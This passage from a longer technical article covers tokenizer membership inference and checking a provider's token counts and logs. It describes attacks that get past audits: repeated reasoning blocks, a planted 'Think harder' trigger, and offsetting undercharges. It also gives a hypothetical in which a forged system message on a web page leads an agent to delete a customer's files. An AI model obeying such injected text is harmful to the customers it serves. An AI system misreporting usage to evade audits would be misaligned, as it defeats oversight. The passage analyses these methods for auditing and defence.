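How much a positive result proves depends on how many of the candidate sites were in the data. With the largest vocabulary, about 97% of the flagged sites would be correct if half of the candidates were included, but only 27% would be if one in 100 were. Either way, a negative result is weak evidence that a site was excluded, because the method misses nearly two-thirds of the included sites.

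Hiding the merge order would not prevent this kind of inference, because it uses only the vocabulary. When Jain and colleagues randomized the order of merges during training, an attacker who knew about the defence still reached an AUC of about 0.71. Removing rare tokens helped more, but roughly 115,000 had to be removed to lower the AUC to about 0.59.

The benchmark favours the attacker, who knows the training procedure and can train shadow tokenizers on the same pool of websites. Commercial developers rarely disclose that much. The tests cover only BPE and English web text. A rare string may also have come from a copy or quotation on another site, so an attacker who correctly infers that the string was in the training data may still be wrong about its source.

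### The tokenizer's data and the model's origin

These methods concern the text used to train the tokenizer. Sawada and Goyal expect that text to resemble the model's training data, but the two can differ, as glitch tokens show. OLMo v1.7, for example, reuses GPT-NeoX's tokenizer, so signs of a website in its vocabulary would be evidence about the data used to train that tokenizer, not about OLMo's own training data.

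OLMo also shows why a shared tokenizer is weak evidence that one model was derived from another. Developers who fine-tune a model usually keep its tokenizer, and NVIDIA notes that hundreds of derived models may use the same one. But a developer can also take a public tokenizer and train a new model from scratch. Suppose 95% of derived models keep the original tokenizer and 10% of independently trained models happen to use it. If investigators start with a 5% estimate that a model is derived, finding the same tokenizer raises that estimate to only 33%.

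It would be stronger evidence if two models shared a tokenizer that nobody else uses, or if both tokenizer files contained the same unusual mistake. Either could show that a developer copied the tokenizer, but not that the developer copied the weights. Different tokenizers don't rule out a common origin, because developers can transplant a new tokenizer into an existing model.

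## Can token counts and token records serve as evidence for an outsider?

Customers who pay by the token see the text of an answer but not how the model generated it, so they have to trust the seller's token count. Outsiders likewise have to trust a log that a company presents as proof of what its model received.

### Two tokens or three

Suppose a model with the toy vocabulary answers a question with the word "lower" and generates it as low + er, or [6, 7]. The provider reports lo + w + er, or [5, 2, 7], and charges for three tokens instead of two, so the customer pays 50% too much. The customer can't disprove the bill from the text, because both sequences decode to "lower". Encoding the text again doesn't help either, because the model may have generated the non-canonical sequence that the provider reported.

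A long series of bills is more informative than a single bill. In Dong and Qin's audit, re-encoding changed fewer than one token in a thousand, so a provider whose counts are always 50% above the canonical ones would have no innocent explanation. A surplus of a fraction of a percent could be genuine. To make this comparison, an outsider also needs the tokenizer the model uses, which the provider may keep secret or misreport by publishing a different one.

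### Why a price per token rewards misreporting

Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?*, describe this as a case of moral hazard, in which one party can profit from actions that the other can't observe. If the model generates the sequence t and the provider reports t′, the provider's profit is

U = r(t′) − c(t) − c_report,

where r is the price, c(t) is the energy cost of generating the answer, and c_report is the cost of preparing a false report. The price depends on the reported tokens and the energy cost on the real ones. At a fixed price per token, every invented token is therefore almost pure profit. Competition can strengthen the incentive. A dishonest provider could charge 20% less per token than an honest rival, report 25% more tokens, earn the same from each answer, and attract customers with the lower advertised price.

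A regulator could require providers to publish the probability of each token they report. Many services use top-p sampling, which limits the next token to the smallest set of most probable tokens whose total probability reaches p. If a provider reports "low" as lo + w, but w is not in this set after lo, the model can't have generated those tokens, and the customer has grounds to contest the bill. Artola Velasco and colleagues prove that finding the longest tokenization that passes this check is NP-hard, so no known method can do it efficiently in every case.

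A dishonest provider can overcharge without finding the longest version. The researchers wrote a simple program that repeatedly takes the token with the highest ID and splits it in two. It then runs the model once over the result and reports the longer version only if every token passes the check. They tested it on answers to 600 prompts from a public chat platform. With Llama-3.2-1B at a temperature of 1.3, which makes the output more varied than usual, the program raised the bill by up to 11.2% with p = 0.99, 1.8% with p = 0.95 and 0.28% with p = 0.90. The extra revenue exceeded the cost of the check for a wide range of profit margins.

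Publishing probabilities would therefore leave the provider little to gain from misreporting at the stricter settings. But the provider also calculates the probabilities and could misreport them too.

### Charging by the character

Artola Velasco and colleagues propose removing the incentive by pricing every tokenization of a text the same. If the token "low" cost less than the tokens "l", "o" and "w" together, a provider that generated "low" would gain by reporting the three letters. If it cost more, a provider that generated the letters would gain by reporting "low". So each token has to cost as much as its characters combined. The researchers prove that, among schemes that add up a price for each token, only those that charge by the character remove the incentive.

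To switch to charging per character, a provider multiplies its price per token by its average number of tokens per character. At 10 dollars per million tokens and 0.25 tokens per character, the new price is 2.50 dollars per million characters. This keeps the average profit margin the same, but the margin on individual answers varies because the provider's costs still depend on tokens. In a simulation with Llama-3.2-1B, a provider that had earned a 20% margin on every answer still made a profit on 92.4% of them after the switch. The answers that lost money had few characters per token, and many were in languages other than English. Speakers of those languages would no longer pay more because of the tokenizer, but providers would have a reason to serve them less willingly or to build better tokenizers.

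Charging by the character doesn't stop a provider from making its model wordier. The contract also has to define a character, since é can be one code point or two. Customers can count characters only in text they can see, but many commercial models write long passages of reasoning before the answer. The customer pays for this reasoning and receives at most a summary of it.

### An audit based on expected length

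Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez (2025), in *Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models*, keep the price per token and look for misreporting with statistics. Their auditor is a trusted third party that knows the model's next-token probabilities, either because the model has open weights or because a regulator has obtained access. The audit works as follows:

1. The auditor sends a prompt and receives the answer as a list of tokens.
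2. It makes its own copy of the model write the same text several times, blocking every token that would depart from the text.
3. It uses these runs to estimate how many tokens the model needs for this text on average.
4. It subtracts the estimate from the reported number of tokens. The difference, E, is positive if the report is longer than expected.
5. It updates a running score M, which starts at 1, by multiplying it by 1 + λE. The weight λ determines how strongly each answer counts.
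6. It accuses the provider if M exceeds 1/α, where α is the highest acceptable risk of a false accusation. Otherwise it continues with the next prompt.

The third step needs a correction because blocking distorts the probabilities. Suppose the text is "low", and the model starts with the token "low" with probability 0.6 or "lo" with probability 0.2. After "lo", it writes "w" with probability 0.1. Ignoring other possibilities, the two tokenizations have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.02, so the true average length is (0.6 × 1 + 0.02 × 2) / 0.62, or about 1.03 tokens. In the blocked runs, the model has to write "w" after "lo", so it produces "lo" + "w" in 25% of runs (0.2 out of 0.8), and the plain average is 1.25 tokens.

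The auditor corrects this by weighting each run by its real probability divided by its probability under blocking. The weights are 0.6 / 0.75 = 0.8 for low and 0.02 / 0.25 = 0.08 for lo + w, and the weighted average approaches 1.03. With only a few runs, this average is still slightly biased. To remove the bias, the auditor makes a random number of runs, seven on average, and adds up the changes in the weighted average from one run to the next, after dividing each change by the probability of reaching that run.

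The score M behaves like the money of a gambler who starts with 1 dollar and bets at fair odds that the next report will be too long. If the provider is honest, E is zero on average, so the gambler has no advantage and has at most a one in 20 chance of ever reaching 20 dollars. With α = 0.05, the risk of accusing an honest provider is therefore at most 5%, however long the audit continues. If λ is 0.07 and the provider adds three tokens to every answer, M grows by 21% per answer and, without random variation, passes 20 after 16 answers. With one added token per answer, this takes 45 answers.

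The guarantee against false accusations holds only if λ is small enough that 1 + λE is never negative for an honest provider. The researchers chose λ separately for each model, using 400 honest answers. When they simulated providers that split up to three tokens per answer, the audit detected them after fewer than about 70 answers. It never flagged an honest provider in 150 attempts for each of three models. It also worked when the provider ran a compressed version of the auditor's model, which made the auditor's probabilities only approximately right.

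The simulated customers asked short English questions, and the models were told to answer briefly. Honest token counts probably vary more in long answers, which would force the auditor to choose a smaller λ and collect more counts. The auditor can collect them openly, because customers can save the token lists from old bills, and the audit may still catch a provider that stops cheating when it hears of it.

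### How to pass an audit and still overcharge

Hoque, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Token Inflation*, attacked this audit and two others, CoIn and PALACE, which deal with hidden reasoning.

In CoIn, the provider divides the reasoning into blocks of 256 tokens and commits to them by supplying hashes. The auditor inspects some of the blocks and scores whether their content fits together and relates to the answer. Hoque and colleagues appended the genuine reasoning to itself several times, and CoIn accepted 1,469% more tokens on average, enough to turn a $100 bill into a $1,569 one. Rejecting identical blocks helped only partly. When the researchers added a random token to each copied block, which changes its hash, CoIn still accepted 687% more tokens.

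After training on examples from the provider, PALACE predicts the length of hidden reasoning from the question and the answer. Rewriting answers in a longer style raised its predictions by 30% on average. The provider can also tamper with the training examples. After the researchers planted the phrase "Think harder" in 5.2% of them, along with false token counts, the phrase raised predictions by 247% on average when it appeared in an answer.

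Both checks are circular because the auditor tests the provider's count against evidence that the provider supplies. A hash shows that a block has not changed since the provider committed to it, but not that the model generated it. A count that agrees with the answer also proves little if the provider can rewrite the answer. The auditor can catch a provider that contradicts itself, but a careful provider can run the published audit in advance and submit only reports that pass.

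The pay-per-token audit is less circular, since the auditor calculates the expected length with its own copy of the model. But it combines the evidence from many answers into one score, so the provider can offset a large overcharge with many small undercharges. Hoque and colleagues added thousands of tokens to every tenth answer and removed a few dozen from each of the others. The table shows the smallest reductions they report going undetected over 1,000 answers.

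| Tokens added to every tenth answer | Tokens taken off the others | Net overcharge |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 24 | 4.2% |
| 5,000 | 37 | 24.7% |
| 10,000 | 41 | 50.85% |

The trick works because the audit multiplies one factor per report, while a bill adds up the token counts. With a weight of λ = 0.01, each report that is 41 tokens too short multiplies M by 0.59, and nine of them multiply it by 0.0087. The report that is 10,000 tokens too long multiplies it by 101. Together, the ten reports multiply M by about 0.87, so the provider looks slightly more honest after every ten answers, although it has charged for 9,631 tokens too many. If the nine short reports were each 40 tokens too short instead, the product would be 1.02, and M would slowly rise.

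### Whether the two results conflict

The attack and the guarantee of detection are compatible because they rest on different assumptions. With a constant λ, Artola Velasco and colleagues guarantee detection only if

log(1 + λI) > λ² Var(E) / (2B²),

where I is the average number of added tokens, Var(E) is the variance of the differences, and B is a lower limit on 1 + λE for honest reports, which can't exceed 1. For the attack with 10,000 tokens and λ = 0.01, the left side is about 2.4 and the right side is at least 450, so the guarantee doesn't apply.

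They also prove a version without this condition, in which λ shrinks with each answer. If λ is 0.01/n for the nth answer, the same false reports push M past 20 at the thirtieth answer. But this proof assumes the provider's policy stays the same. A provider that knew how λ shrinks could report honestly until λ was very small and then start to overcharge.

The two papers also differ in what the provider must report. The audit assumes a list of tokens that decodes to the visible text, whereas the attack changes only the reported number of tokens. The answers in the experiment averaged about 1,900 tokens, or roughly 7,600 bytes at four bytes per token. No tokenization can have more tokens than the text has bytes, so an auditor could reject a claim of 11,900 tokens for such an answer without a statistical test. The undercharges would be difficult too. The canonical tokenization is usually close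 to the shortest one, so a list with 41 fewer tokens may not exist. A provider that has to submit real token lists could therefore gain much less than 50.85%.

Hoque and colleagues also report that the auditor's estimates were too high even for honest reports, which let them add 2,000 tokens to every other answer undetected. The estimates may have been too high because they used public collections of reasoning texts, while the proof that the estimates are unbiased covers only text that the audited model generated. The overestimates don't affect the 50.85% figure, because that experiment used the true counts instead.

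### What a sufficient record contains

Disputes can also concern the input. Suppose an AI agent reads a web page and then deletes a customer's files. The customer believes the page contained a forged system message and that the operator's software encoded the message's markers as reserved IDs. The operator denies this and produces a log. The table lists what the log must contain for an outsider to check the claim.

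| Item in the record | What remains unproved without it |
|---|---|
| Raw bytes of every message, with their source | What the user or web page supplied, since a normalizer may have changed it |
| Token IDs of the whole input and output | Whether a marker was a reserved ID or ordinary text, and how the model split its own answer |
| Hashes of the tokenizer's files and the chat template | Which text each ID stood for, and which text the template added |
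| Software versions and tokenizer settings | Whether a mismatch comes from a false record or from different flags or Unicode tables |
| Hash of the model's weights | Which model read the tokens |
| Sampling settings, random seed and sampler version | Whether the model would have chosen these output tokens |
| Dated signature or hash, given to the customer with the answer | Whether the operator rewrote the record later |

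With the first four items, an outsider can load the right tokenizer, apply the template to the raw messages, encode the result and compare the IDs with the log. The model's earlier answers may be tokenized non-canonically, so for those the outsider should instead check that the IDs decode to the recorded text and match the IDs logged when the model generated them.

To settle the dispute about the files, the outsider would need both the token IDs and the raw page. The token IDs would show whether the input contained a reserved marker, but the template inserts the same markers, so the outsider would need the raw page to see where each one came from. The raw page doesn't show how the operator's software encoded the markers.

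An operator that can't keep customers' text for privacy reasons could store only its hash, and the customer could supply the original in a dispute. *IMMACULATE* (2026) proposes a system for auditing providers that also keeps the model confidential, because the provider publishes a hash of the model without revealing its weights. With each answer, the provider sends the customer a cryptographic commitment to the scores the model calculated for the possible next tokens. The provider has to store about 1 kilobyte per token, which it can delete after a fixed period if nobody asks for an audit.

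Even a complete record doesn't prove that the model ran on the recorded tokens. The operator in the example could have fed the model reserved IDs, then encoded the same page again with a safe encoder and logged the harmless result. The hashes and IDs in the log would all be consistent. *Where Did My Tokens Go?* (2026), a paper on verifiable billing, surveys proposals for signed usage records that assign token consumption to particular agents, and for attestations that link each output to its request across several companies' services. A signature makes it easier to hold the signer responsible for a false record, but doesn't prevent them from signing one. To rule out a false record, the outsider needs evidence about the computation itself.

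### Trusted hardware

Some processors have a trusted execution environment, or enclave, which runs a program in isolation from the computer's owner. The processor can sign a statement, called an attestation, that identifies the program. An outsider who trusts the manufacturer can then rely on the program's output even if they don't trust the provider.

Hoque and colleagues suggest a small enclave that only counts tokens and signs a receipt for each request. For visible text, this prevents the provider from generating low + er and charging for lo + w + er, provided the count covers the tokens the model produced. The enclave doesn't work for hidden reasoning, because the provider could send invented reasoning through it and get a valid receipt. To prevent this, the attestation would also have to cover the model's computation. Researchers have designed ways to protect or check computations on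 graphics processors, but Hoque and colleagues did not build such a system, and they consider its cost at large scale an open question.

An enclave also protects only the steps inside it. If the tokenizer runs outside the enclave, the attestation shows that the model processed certain token IDs but not that those IDs came from the customer's message.

### Cryptographic proofs

A zero-knowledge proof can show that a provider ran a particular model on a particular input without revealing the weights. The customer doesn't have to trust a chip manufacturer or an auditor. But these proofs are slow to generate. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites one system that takes about 44 minutes per token for a model with 7 billion parameters, and another that takes 13 minutes for each pass through a model with 13 billion. At 13 minutes per token, a 2,000-token answer would take about 18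 days to prove, plus the time for the required commitments.

Auditors can reduce the work by checking only a random sample of requests, as *IMMACULATE* proposes. Sampling can reveal a provider that routinely overcharges, but a customer who disputes one answer needs that answer checked. As with hardware, a proof that begins with token IDs does not show what text they came from. To show that, the proof would have to include the tokenizer, or the customer would have to encode the text separately.

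### Running the model again

A third party with the weights can repeat the computation, most simply by running the model with the same input and seed and checking for an identical answer. However, rounding differences can change the output. Karvonen and colleagues mention an experiment in which a large Qwen model gave 80 different answers in 1,000 runs on the same prompt, even though it always chose the most probable token.

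Strict control of the hardware and software can prevent this. *EigenAI* (2026) reports running 1,000 prompts repeatedly on two machines with the same type of Nvidia processor. A combined hash of the prompt, the model's scores and the output tokens matched in all 10,000 runs. On a different type of processor, the scores differed by about one part in ten million, which is enough to change the hash.

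Karvonen and colleagues developed a method that tolerates such differences and starts from logged token IDs. The provider records the input IDs, the output IDs and the random seed. The verifier then proceeds as follows:

1. It gives the model the whole recorded sequence at once. This is typically three to five times faster than generating the answer, because the model can process many tokens in parallel.
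2. At each position in the output, it reads the model's score for every possible next token.
3. It uses the seed to recreate the random numbers from the original run, multiplies them by the temperature and adds them to the scores.
4. It compares the token with the highest total to the token in the record. The difference between their totals, δ, is zero if they are the same token.
5. It averages δ over many tokens and checks whether the result is higher than normal rounding would produce.

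Suppose low has a total of 7.200. If the record contains lo with a total of 7.199, rounding could have reversed their order. If lo's total is instead 3.1, the provider's model almost certainly didn't choose it under the stated settings. The method should therefore expose a provider that generated low + er and reported lo + w + er, although Karvonen and colleagues tested it on other kinds of deviation. The customer should choose the seed, or the provider should commit to it in advance, so that the provider can't search for a seed that fits a false record.

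In the experiments, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly between an honest provider and the verifier. The method reliably detected a heavily compressed version of the model within 300 output tokens. Detecting subtler changes typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens, and the smallest changes sometimes could not be distinguished from the effects of different hardware. A single short answer may therefore be enough to prove a major falsification, but not a small change to the model.

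The verifier also needs the provider's exact sampling code. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) gives an example from Ollama, a program for running models locally. When only one token is left after top-p filtering, Ollama picks it without drawing a random number. A verifier that draws one anyway would use the wrong random numbers from then on and could mistake a genuine record for a false one.

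Other verification methods compare fingerprints of the model's internal activity. These methods need fewer tokens and no shared seed, but Karvonen and colleagues point out that they prove only that the model processed a sequence. A provider could write any text, run the model over it and obtain valid fingerprints. It could do the same with a padded token list, so fingerprints alone can't verify a bill.

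| Method | Whom or what the outsider has to trust | Main cost | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enclave that counts tokens | The chip manufacturer and the counting program | Special hardware | Whether the model generated the hidden reasoning |
| Enclave that runs the model | The chip manufacturer and the whole program | Special hardware, at a cost still unknown at large scale | The tokenizer, if it runs outside |
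| Cryptographic proof | The proof system and the published hash of the model | Minutes of computing per token | The tokenizer, if the proof doesn't include it |
| Re-execution with a shared seed | The third party that runs the model | One extra pass per checked answer | Small changes in short answers, and the origin of the input IDs |

Re-execution is the most practical of these methods for open-weight models. Customers can check a provider's answers today without a shared seed if the provider lets them request the most probable token every time. But a dishonest provider could recognise such requests and behave well only for them. For closed models, the checker has to be someone the provider trusts with the weights. If the reasoning is hidden, the checker also has to see the reasoning tokens.

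To verify the input, the outsider must also encode the original messages with the reference tokenizer and compare the IDs with the record. This takes very little compute, and the customer can do it without the model's weights if the provider discloses the input IDs, the tokenizer and the template.
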